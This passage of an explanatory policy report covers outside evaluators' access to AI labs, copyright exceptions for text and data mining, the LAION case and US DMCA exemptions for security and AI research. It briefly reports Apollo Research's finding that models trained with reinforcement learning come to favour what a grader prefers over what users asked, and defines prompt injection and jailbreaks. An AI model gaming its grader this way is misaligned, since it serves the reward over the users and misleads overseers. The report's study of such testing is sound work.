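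| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Can require some redactions, with no veto over the risk analysis |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, and records of interventions and monitoring | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
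| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Can request redaction of any non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it. This is a large omission from the public report, given the risks of internal use. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company should at least read it.

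OpenAI can also redact more than the forum's third condition allows, because "non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator goes inside to see. How much this matters depends on how often OpenAI uses the right, which nobody will know until the reports come out.

Apollo's terms on staff interviews are the most restrictive part of its agreement. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have to let OpenAI know first. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it from other evidence.

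There is a reasonable case for checking interviews this way, since an engineer may misremember something or know only part of the story, and a public report shouldn't present a guess as the company's position. But a requirement to check facts with OpenAI before publication would address this without giving the company control over who talks to whom. Apollo has one useful protection, which is that if OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

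Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considered interviews important because employees point out what outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the approved list. It also said embedded evaluations had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

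Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. The accord is much easier to meet than the pledge. The programme falls clearly short of "employee-like access", and Transluce says the same of its own part in it.

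Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is still an improvement on the contracts of a year earlier. According to excerpts from those contracts, the terms were confidential and OpenAI had to approve publications in writing. Transluce has now published its terms in detail and has editorial control of its report. It also plans to list every request for access that OpenAI approved or declined. Apollo Research has an equivalent right, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the pilot. Such a right doesn't require OpenAI to grant access, but it lets others see when OpenAI has refused.

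### What companies fear, and what access has achieved

The companies have real reasons for caution. Anthropic says some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, while other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a company deciding whether to send an evaluator its weights would want to know about the incidents.

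Security is an argument for embedding evaluators at least as much as for keeping them out. If they work on the company's premises and devices, the weights and logs never have to leave. Charnock and colleagues give stronger security as one of their main arguments for embedding. Security is a weaker reason for requiring an evaluator who is already in the building, using a company laptop, to get permission to talk to an engineer.

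Voluntary access has produced useful research. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI estimated how dangerous they could become if someone fine-tuned them for harm. Few outside groups could have afforded to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users have asked for. Outsiders could hardly have found this by testing only the finished product.

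These examples probably give too favourable a picture, because they come from projects that a company agreed to host and results that it allowed to be published. Nobody can count the studies that companies declined or that researchers never proposed. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic show that a willing company can tolerate unwelcome conclusions, but not how a less willing one would behave.

### Who can end it

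A company can close a customer's account, ignore an application or decline to submit its next model to a government institute. An embedded evaluator is in a somewhat stronger position because a signed agreement gives it a claim to whatever the company has promised. But the agreement lasts only for a set period. The promise may also be narrow, and it may shrink, as Apollo has complained it did in its own pilot.

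Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce raises the dispute first with its contact at OpenAI, then with the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is formally independent of management, but it is part of the board of the foundation behind OpenAI. The procedure includes no regulator or outside arbitrator. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled the details.

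## What do copyright exceptions for research allow?

A copyright exception comes from a statute, so a publisher can't withdraw it the way an AI company can let its agreement with an outside evaluator lapse. For researchers who work with large collections, the most important exceptions are those for text and data mining.

Mining needs an exception because computers copy what they analyse. A pharmacologist who reads fifty articles about a drug and notes its side effects copies nothing that copyright protects. To search 200,000 articles for the same side effects, she has to download them, convert them into a common format and store them while her software runs. Each step reproduces the articles, which is the copyright owner's exclusive right. Anyone may use the facts she wants, but her software can't extract them without copying the sentences that contain them.

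European researchers also face a separate EU right that protects databases against the extraction of their contents. Older EU law included exceptions for research and for temporary copies. But member states could choose whether to adopt the research exceptions, and a researcher who keeps her copies to check her results can't safely rely on the exception for temporary copies.

### The EU directive, step by step

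Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires every member state to let research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to mine them for scientific research. A research organisation is a university, institute or other body whose main goal is research, or teaching that includes research. It must either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It can work with companies and use their tools, but it doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to its results.

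The organisation must also have *lawful access* to the works, which can come from a subscription, an open-access licence or the work being freely available online. Researchers may keep their copies as long as the research requires, including to verify results, if they store them securely. Copyright owners can't opt out, and under the directive member states should not compensate them, on the grounds that any harm would be minimal.

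Article 4 is for everyone else, including companies, and allows mining for any purpose. Like Article 3, it requires lawful access, but it lets owners opt out by expressly reserving their rights. For material on the public internet, they should do this in a machine-readable form. Article 4 also covers computer programs, which Article 3 does not.

The contract override in Article 7 makes any contract term that conflicts with Article 3 unenforceable, but it doesn't cover Article 4. A publisher's contract can therefore forbid a pharmaceutical company to mine its journals, while the same clause in a university's licence has no effect.

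Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* argues that a university can have lawful access for mining even if its licence forbids mining. Otherwise, copyright owners could use the lawful-access condition to bring back the terms that Article 7 overrides. The condition still gives publishers some leverage, because nothing in these articles obliges them to sell a university a subscription or limits what they may charge for one.

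### How other countries compare

The United Kingdom adopted its exception in 2014, as section 29A of its copyright act. Japan's Article 30-4, in force since 2019, is broader. It allows uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings a work expresses, and it gives data analysis as an example. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 has a specific exception for "computational data analysis" in section 244.

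The US copyright statute has no exception for text and data mining, so researchers rely on fair use. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court held that scanning millions of books to make them searchable was fair use.

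| Law | Who benefits, and for what purpose | Can a contract forbid it? | Sharing the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and heritage institutions, for scientific research | No | Researchers may keep them securely, but Article 3 gives no right to publish them |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose, unless the owner opts out | Yes | Miners may keep them only as long as the mining requires |
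| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access, for non-commercial research | No | Only with the owner's permission |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone, for analysis and other "non-enjoyment" uses that don't unreasonably harm the owner | No express rule | Allowed where necessary for the same kind of use |
| Singapore, section 244 | Anyone with lawful access, including companies, for computational analysis | No | Only to verify results or to collaborate on the same research |
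| US, fair use | Anyone, if the four factors favour the use | Usually yes | Depends on the case |

In all five jurisdictions, researchers can publish their findings because copyright doesn't protect statistics or patterns. Sharing the collected texts is much harder, which is a problem because another team often can't check a mining study without them. The EU directive eases this problem slightly by noting that older exceptions may cover peer review and joint research.

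Japan's law is the most permissive as written, and it covers companies as well as universities. Courts can apply American law to techniques nobody foresaw, but a researcher may not know whether her work counts as fair use until somebody sues her.

### A subscription that forbids mining

Suppose the pharmacologist works at a German university that subscribes to all 200,000 articles. The licence forbids automated downloading and mining, and the publisher's server cuts off any user who downloads more than 100 articles in a day. At 100 articles a day, she would need about five and a half years to collect them all.

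Article 3 permits the researcher to make the copies. Article 7 makes the licence term unenforceable, so the publisher can't win damages from the university for breaking it. But the publisher's server still stops her after the hundredth article, because overriding the contract doesn't change the software.

The directive has a separate remedy for technical blocks, taken from the EU's 2001 copyright directive. Owners get the first chance to fix the problem, for example by offering a bulk download on request. If they don't, the member state must take measures to ensure that researchers with lawful access get the means to use the exception. In Germany, section 95b of the copyright act lets a researcher sue the owner for those means. In Hohfeld's terms, she then has a claim as well as a permission, but the claim covers only works she can already read.

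The publisher would probably answer that the download limit protects its server. Article 3 allows measures to keep networks and databases secure, provided that they go no further than necessary. A limit that makes a project take five years looks hard to justify if the publisher could schedule the downloads overnight. But the researcher may have to go to court to establish that, and a doctoral student's funding could run out before the case ends.

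She would be unwise to bypass the block herself. In July 2026 a Munich court found that the music generator Suno had no lawful access to songs it had scraped from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Anyone can listen to those songs on YouTube, so the fault lay in how Suno copied them. Suno is a company, and a court might be more lenient with a university that has a paid subscription. But if she bypasses the block, she could still lose the lawful access that her permission depends on.

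Elsewhere she would be worse off:

- In the UK, the licence term is equally unenforceable. She can complain to the government about a technical block, but that procedure excludes works supplied online on agreed contractual terms, which describes most journal subscriptions. The EU dropped the same exclusion for mining in 2019.
- In Singapore, the term is void, but section 244 has no procedure for lifting the block.
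- In Japan, Article 30-4 has no such procedure either, and she can't be sure that the term is void.
- In the United States, fair use may well cover her copies, but the publisher can still enforce the licence. The American exemption for breaking locks in order to mine texts wouldn't help her with a subscription that expires.

### Kneschke v LAION

The best-known European case on data mining for research concerns a single photograph. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, with a description of each image but not the images themselves. To build it in 2021, LAION took an existing American list of links and descriptions, downloaded the images and used software to discard entries whose image and description matched poorly. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over the download of a preview of one of his pictures from a stock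 agency whose website prohibited access by bots.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his case in September 2024, and the city's higher regional court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. The appeal court found that LAION had copied the photograph without consent but that both German mining exceptions justified the copying, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), which translates a press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

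The court held that, under the research exception, LAION was a research organisation and that building the dataset was applied research, because the process was methodical, verifiable and aimed at producing future knowledge. AI companies could also use the dataset, but this made no difference because LAION gave it to everyone. The court also found that those companies had no decisive influence over LAION, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025).

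LAION also won under the general exception, but on narrower grounds. The agency had written its ban on bots in ordinary prose, and Kneschke had not shown that machines could read such a ban in 2021. The lower court had suggested that plain language might be enough, as Law360 reported. A company that scrapes the web today can't rely much on the ruling, because current language models easily understand a sentence forbidding bots. Universities are better protected, because the research exception applies whatever the website's terms are.

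Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, agreed that the download was a copy, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means analysing large amounts of data, while LAION had only compared one picture at a time with its caption. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a model example of mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. LAION's argument seems stronger, since the directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, and LAION repeated the comparison billions of times.

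The court had not ruled by early December. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for the decision. The court may refer questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, and a final answer could then take much longer.

LAION's case is about building a dataset, and courts have not settled whether the exceptions also cover training a model on one. In November 2025 a Munich court held that they cover preparing the data but not the training itself, according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). But in a case against Google, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that Article 4 generally does allow training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

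His opinion doesn't bind the court. He also considered the training questions hypothetical in that case and reserved the right to refine his view. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), adds that he considers access unlawful when a chatbot circumvents an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, to get it. He applied this to barriers against extracting a publication as well as those against reading it, much as the Munich court did with Suno.

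### Have exceptions led to more research?

The evidence suggests that copyright exceptions help research, but it is not strong. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2015), in *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, compared countries by the share of their academic output that concerned data mining. The share was significantly lower where researchers probably needed the owners' consent to mine. Among the countries where they probably needed consent, those with a stronger rule of law had less data mining research. The second result is more persuasive, because a restrictive copyright law should matter most where people obey it.

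But the study shows a correlation, and countries with permissive laws may also have had better computer science departments. Mining is also hard to measure from publication records. A paper on data mining may analyse hospital records or sensor readings, for which copyright hardly matters, while a historian who mines newspapers may never use the term. The data also predate the 2019 directive, so they can't show whether Article 3 worked.

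Palmedo (2019), in *The Impact of Copyright Exceptions for Researchers on Scholarly Output*, studied research exceptions of all kinds and found that scholars in countries with more generous exceptions went on to publish more. The relationship was stronger in poorer countries. Because Palmedo looked at publications in later years, it is less likely that a rise in research caused the change in the law. But a government that wants more science might widen its exceptions and raise its research budget at about the same time, and the budget could account for the extra papers.

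A better test would compare fields that depend on copyrighted texts with fields that don't, before and after each country changed its law. The dates of these changes differ, since many member states missed the June 2021 deadline for adopting the directive. Even this test would miss some of the benefit, because an exception also protects researchers who would have mined the texts without one.

### The case for licensing

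Publishers can reasonably argue that they should license mining instead. A publisher can supply clean, uniform files, which are more useful than hundreds of thousands of scraped web pages, and preparing them costs money. Bulk downloads can overload a server. A collection of complete articles is also valuable to pirates, and the publisher can't control how well a university guards it. Commercial developers may also benefit from copies a non-profit made under a research exception, as LAION's dataset illustrates.

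However, licences tend to come with conditions. When the publisher Elsevier opened its journals to text-mining by academics in 2014, it provisionally limited each researcher to 10,000 articles a week and to quoting snippets of up to 200 characters (Van Noorden, *Elsevier opens its papers to text-mining*, 2014). At that rate, downloading a million articles would have taken almost two years. A researcher who needs journals from forty publishers may have to negotiate forty such agreements, and one refusal could leave a gap that biases her results. Licensing also gives publishers a say in which questions people study, which matters when researchers want to check how often those publishers' journals print faulty statistics.

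The universities have usually paid for the articles already, and mining them rarely replaces a sale, because a chart of word frequencies is no substitute for the articles themselves. Security is a fair concern, but Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* notes that nobody had reported a security breach involving the collections that American universities built under their exemption.

The case for an exception seems stronger for non-commercial research than for commercial mining. Publishers can still sell better files and faster downloads to universities that already have the right to mine. They have a better argument for charging commercial miners, and Article 4 lets them do so by opting out of its exception.

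American researchers face another risk. Authors Alliance, a group that supports authors who want their work to circulate widely, worries that a use which is fair today might stop being fair once publishers offer a suitable licence. The US Copyright Office had put considerable weight on the lack of a workable licensing market. Article 3 is less exposed to this risk because the directive lets member states switch off its teaching exception where suitable licences are easily available, but has no such provision for mining.

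### Works on a page and models on a server

These exceptions help AI researchers who build their own datasets or train their own models. A university can download public web pages to study how training data shape a model's behaviour, even if the website's terms forbid it.

Copyright exceptions for research are of little use for studying a closed frontier model. Article 3 only allows researchers to copy works they can lawfully access, and an outsider has no lawful access to the weights. Even if she got a copy, Article 3 might not apply, because it excludes computer programs. It is unsettled whether weights count as a program, or whether copyright protects them at all.

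Customers have lawful access to a model's replies, but Article 7 overrides only those of the developer's terms of service that conflict with the exception, which covers copying protected works in order to mine them. It might override a ban on collecting and analysing protected text, but probably not a ban on trying to jailbreak the model, since nobody needs a copyright exception to send a prompt.

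The remedy for technical blocks also requires lawful access. A German court could order a publisher to let the pharmacologist download articles that her university already pays for, but it could not use that rule to order an AI company to show her activations, checkpoints or logs that she has no lawful access to.

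## How did US law come to protect security research, and why was AI research refused?

In the United States, section 1201 of the DMCA bans bypassing an *access control*, a technical lock such as encryption. A researcher can therefore break the law by opening a file that copyright law would let her copy. Suppose a film scholar decrypts a DVD she owns to quote ten seconds of it. The quotation may well be fair use, but the studio could still sue her for breaking the encryption. Courts disagree about how closely such a claim has to be tied to copyright infringement.

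Congress passed the ban in 1998 because digital technology let people make and send near-perfect copies in huge numbers. But computer programs are copyrighted too, so the ban also covers the code inside cars, pacemakers and voting machines. Manufacturers often lock this code, and a security researcher must get past the lock to examine it for flaws.

A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Breaking digital locks wilfully and for financial gain is also a crime, with up to five years in prison for a first offence. Most academics have little reason to fear prison, but a consultant who tests security for a living might worry more.

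The law at first discouraged security research. In 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America warned the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten that presenting his team's paper on weaknesses in music watermarks could lead to legal action. The team withdrew the paper from one conference and presented it at another a few months later. In 2005 Felten and his student J. Alex Halderman learned that software on Sony BMG's music CDs left buyers' computers open to attack. People kept playing the CDs while the two held back their findings and consulted lawyers.

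### The exception that Congress wrote

The statute has a permanent exception for security testing, section 1201(j). It lets someone get past a lock to find or fix a security flaw in a computer or network, if the owner or operator agrees.

A researcher who buys a phone can give herself permission to test it, but she would need a hospital's consent to test its network. Under the statute, courts must also consider whether she used what she learned solely to promote the security of the owner or operator, or shared it directly with the developer. A professor who publishes a flaw so that everyone with the same phone can protect themselves has a broader aim, and she can't be certain a court would accept it. The exception also applies only if the testing breaks no other law, so a researcher in a dispute over a computer-crime statute could lose this protection too.

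### How the triennial rulemaking works

Congress also set up a procedure for granting temporary exemptions. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, gathers evidence and recommends which exemptions to grant. The Librarian of Congress then decides. The first round in 2000 produced two exemptions, while the Register recommended more than two dozen in 2024, according to the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

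The 2024 round took about 16 months. The office called for petitions in June 2023 and received 38 to renew existing exemptions and 11 for new or broader ones, which it grouped into seven classes. Supporters submitted written evidence, followed by opponents and then supporters again, and the office held three days of hearings by Zoom. As the statute requires, the Register consulted the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. She sent her recommendation to the Librarian on 18 October 2024. The Librarian adopted it in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024), and the exemptions took effect on 28 October.

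Petitioners carry the burden of proof. Under the standard in the Federal Register (2024), they must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The Register of Copyrights also weighs the effect on research, teaching and criticism, and on the market for the works. Petitioners must show that section 1201 itself hinders the use, not only that the use is lawful and valuable. The AI petition later failed on this requirement.

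The evidence can be quite ordinary. A group representing fans who make remix videos supported its renewal petition with an academic's statement that these fans prefer footage ripped from discs because it is sharp enough to withstand editing.

Every exemption expires after three years. Since 2018 the office has had a faster procedure for renewals, but somebody still has to file a petition, and an exemption can lapse if nobody does. In 2023 nobody asked to renew the one that let people with physical disabilities get past locks on video games to use alternative controllers, so the Register did not recommend it for renewal. The faster procedure renews an exemption only as it stands, so anyone who wants to change the wording has to file a new petition and prove the case for the change.

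This takes a lot of work from people who mostly want permission to do lawful things. In *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg (2026) estimates that dozens of organisations spent thousands of hours and wrote thousands of pages for the 2024 round.

### How the security-research exemption grew

The Librarian's first exemptions for security research were very narrow. One in 2006 covered CDs like Sony's, and another in 2010 covered certain video games. A group of computer scientists, including Felten, Halderman, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, then asked for a much broader exemption, which the Librarian granted in part in October 2015.

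| Round | What researchers could test | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and implantable medical devices not used for patients | New exemption, with a 12-month delay for everything except voting machines |
| 2018 | Any lawfully acquired device, or someone else's system with the owner's or operator's permission | Dropped the list of devices and the requirement of a "controlled" setting |
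| 2021 | As in 2018 | Dropped the condition that the research break no other law |
| 2024 | As in 2018 | Renewed without changes |

The delay in 2015 gave the agencies that regulate cars and medical devices time to prepare. The list of devices was a more lasting problem, because it left out most industrial and commercial equipment. A researcher could examine a family car but not the controls of a water plant, even if she had bought the same equipment second-hand and tested it in her own laboratory. The word "controlled" also made it unclear whether researchers could run tests outside a laboratory. Since 2018 the rule has only required a setting designed to avoid harm to people.

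Before 2021, a researcher who broke some other law could also lose her copyright exemption, so one mistake exposed her to two sets of penalties. The 2021 change replaced that condition with a warning that other laws still apply and that the exemption is no defence to them.

The researcher must still act solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. She must use what she learns primarily to make that type of device or its users safer, and she must not handle it in a way that helps people infringe copyright.

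The voting-machine exemption shows what a permission can achieve when researchers can buy what they want to study. In 2017 the hacker conference DEF CON opened a "voting village" with machines that its organisers had bought on eBay and at government auctions. Participants found a way into every machine that weekend. The manufacturers had no duty to help, but they could not easily stop the tests because they no longer owned the machines.

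For software on someone else's computer, the 2018 exemption requires the researcher to get permission from the computer's owner or operator. For a closed frontier model, that is normally the company whose model she wants to test, so the exemption gives her no access she couldn't already get by asking.

### Text mining and its conditions

Text and data mining has its own exemption, with many more conditions. The Librarian first granted it in 2021, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021) limits it to scholarly research and teaching. The exemption covers films and most electronic texts, including e-books. For example, a literary scholar can break the encryption on several thousand e-books to build a searchable collection and trace how novelists describe illness.

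The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* sets out the current terms. The scholar must belong to a nonprofit college or university, or work under the direction of someone who does. The university must own its copies or have a licence with no time limit. It must also protect the collection with security measures agreed with copyright owners or, if there is no agreement, with the measures it uses for its own most confidential information. The university must explain those measures if an owner makes a reasonable request.

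The Librarian loosened some of these terms in 2024. Scholars can now look at the texts while mining them; previously, they could do so only to check their results. A scholar at another nonprofit university can also use the collection for her own project, not just to collaborate or replicate a result. She must log in through the secure system of the university that holds the collection, and that university can't send her a copy, as a comparison in Open Casebook's *Week 11* explains.

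Some of these conditions are easy to justify, since a leak of several thousand unlocked e-books could do real damage. The affiliation requirement is harder to defend because it shuts out journalists and independent scholars however well they protect their files. *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (Howard-Sukhil, 2024) lists this requirement and the limits on sharing among the problems that a better exemption would address.

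The exemption has some value for AI research. In October 2026, the Copyright Office wrote in reply to the Association of American Publishers that the exemption allows researchers to break digital locks to compile training data for AI models (Gayed, 2026, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*). A university team's copying would still have to qualify as fair use.

### The 2024 petition on AI research

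Security researchers could safely report security flaws, but people who tested AI models for bias or harmful content did not know whether they were protected. The exemption covers security flaws, such as a chatbot showing one customer another customer's messages. Few people would call it a security flaw if a chatbot recommended worse jobs to applicants with foreign names, though that flaw is also serious.

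A petition filed in 2023 asked for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. Supporters later broadened the proposal to good-faith research on "trustworthiness", which also covered discrimination and other harmful outputs. The exemption would have let researchers bypass access controls on AI systems for this work, much as security researchers can on other software. Research on whether a model deceives its users might well have qualified.

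The U.S. Copyright Office held a hearing on 17 April 2024. The panel, listed in the office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), included the Hacking Policy Council, which represents security companies, and HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting bugs. Both supported the proposal, as did Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and lead author of the safe-harbor paper discussed earlier.

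The opposition came mainly from copyright industries. It included a coalition of film, music and games companies, the app developers' trade association ACT, and the organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. No frontier AI company sat on the panel. Opponents argued that the proposal was too broad and that its supporters hadn't identified the locks that were stopping them.

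The Hacking Policy Council's submission to the office included a statement from Boucher, a trust and safety researcher who wrote that a service had banned him for testing its AI. His statement described the problem well, but it also helps to explain why the petition failed, since the service did not need section 1201 to close his account.

The petition had support inside the government. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that NTIA favoured an exemption similar to the one for security research. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support of protecting AI research. But NTIA only advises, and in October 2024 the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended that the Librarian refuse the exemption.

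### Why the Register refused

Perlmutter concluded that the harm researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved their problem. Boucher would still have been banned even if Congress had repealed section 1201.

She also concluded that common ways of testing a hosted model do not appear to violate the section. These include jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, which means inserting instructions into the text a model reads so that it ignores its original ones. People who type strange prompts are using the access the company gave them, and though the model may produce a reply the company tried to prevent, they haven't broken a lock on the program to get it.

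Two organisations that follow the issue described the outcome as a partial success. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* said that the ruling had reduced researchers' legal risk but had not given them the full protection they had requested. A court could still read the statute differently, because the Register's view of what counts as circumvention does not bind judges as an exemption would.

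The office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, explained the disagreement with NTIA on a press call. She said NTIA tends to look at policy, while the Copyright Office asks what section 1201 authorizes it to do. The Register also stressed in the recommendation that a refusal was no judgement on the value of the research, and suggested that Congress and other agencies might be able to help.

Her reasoning seems right for models that run on a company's servers, which most of the supporters wanted to test. Even NTIA's version might have done little for them if it had copied the security exemption's requirement that the operator give permission, because a company could have refused.

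The argument is weaker for AI that people own. Imagine a researcher who buys a car and wants to know whether its driver-assistance system detects dark-skinned pedestrians less reliably. The manufacturer has encrypted the software. The exemption protects her if she decrypts it to look for a way to hijack the brakes, because that is security research, but it may not protect her if she decrypts it to measure bias. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that has a purpose other than security.

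In these cases section 1201 is the obstacle, and an exemption would remove it. They will matter more as companies put capable models into phones, cars and household robots. But the 2024 petitioners' strongest evidence concerned online services, and they needed to prove harm from the lock itself. A petition based on a few encrypted devices that researchers had bought but were afraid to open would probably have had a better chance.

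Supporters could also reply that an exemption would have few drawbacks and would reassure researchers who can't easily tell a software filter from an access control. But the Register's statement on prompting provides some of that reassurance without creating a new exemption for film studios to oppose.

### What an exemption leaves in place

Even a broad exemption from section 1201 would have removed only one source of liability. A researcher might send a chatbot thousands of fictitious loan applications to see whether it treats ethnic groups differently. If the company's terms of service forbid the test, the company could still sue her or close her account, because the exemption would not override those terms.

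Section 1201 separately bans making and supplying tools for circumvention, which could be a problem for a researcher who writes software to get past a lock. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from this ban. A researcher who is allowed to unlock a device may therefore be taking a risk if she gives her tool to a colleague with the same permission, and researchers who lack the skill to write such tools may get little from their permission. The permanent exception in section 1201(j) is narrow, but unlike the temporary one, it covers tools made solely for the testing it allows.

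The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the authorisation they have. It also lets some victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000.

For years researchers worried that breaking a website's terms of service could count as a crime under this act. The Supreme Court reduced that risk in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he searched a database he was allowed to use, even though he did so for a forbidden purpose. The court treated access as either allowed or not, but left open whether a contract alone can forbid it. The loan-application test looks fairly safe while the company lets the researcher use its chatbot. The risk is much greater if she returns under another name after the company has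 banned her and told her to stay away.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. It took its definition of such research largely from the copyright exemption. It also said that breaking an ordinary website's terms of service should not by itself lead to charges.

The policy instructs only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from applying its own computer-crime law. A later attorney general could also withdraw it. Like the copyright exemption, it protects research on security flaws but may not cover research on bias or deception. Cybersecurity researchers have at least an exemption, a charging policy and some protection for sharing information. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the legal position of independent AI research is much less clear.

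The policy suggests a reason to want an AI exemption that the Register's argument doesn't address. The exemption for security research has probably had influence beyond its legal effect. By 2022, the Copyright Office had spent years working out what good-faith security research meant, and the Justice Department could use the resulting definition for a statute over which the office had no power. A definition of good-faith AI research might have spread in the same way, to prosecutors or even to companies' terms of service. This is speculative, and the Librarian can't grant an exemption on that basis.

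### The tenth rulemaking

The current exemptions last until October 2027, and the round that will replace them is under way. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and the office reviewed 43 requests for renewal. Blaze and Bellovin, who helped win the 2015 exemption, were among those who asked to renew it, in a *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

On 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office said that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption but one, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The exemptions for security research and text mining are among those to be recommended for renewal.

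Eight petitioners asked to keep the exemption for repairing medical devices, but Philips, the medical-technology association AdvaMed and a group of entertainment trade associations opposed them. AdvaMed supplied sworn statements from device executives, and the office decided that this evidence cast doubt on the existing record, so supporters now have to prove their case from the beginning. Eight weeks earlier, as Gayed notes, a federal appeals court had upheld the dismissal of the device makers' lawsuit against the same exemption. A company that loses in court can therefore try again at the next renewal, and researchers who rely on an exemption have to be ready to defend it every three years.

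The office has grouped the new and contested proposals into ten classes. Gayed mentions captioning, video games, repair and software that tracks what people watch on smart televisions. Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* describes petitions for permission to copy discs whose promised digital versions have disappeared. Neither mentions a proposal on AI research, but neither lists every class. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and hearings will follow in the spring. Anyone who missed the August deadline must wait for the next round, whose exemptions would start in October 2030.

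The leadership of the Copyright Office is also in dispute. President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in May 2025 and Perlmutter two days later. Perlmutter sued on 22 May, according to Copyright Society's *Breaking News the Copyright Office and AI*. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court declined to let the administration remove her while her case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*.

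So far the dispute does not seem to have delayed the rulemaking, which has followed much the same timetable as the last one, but it could still affect the result. If Perlmutter lost her case before October 2027, a successor might make the final recommendation, and the Librarian, who makes the decision, could also be new. An opponent of an exemption might also argue in court that whoever approved it did not validly hold the office.

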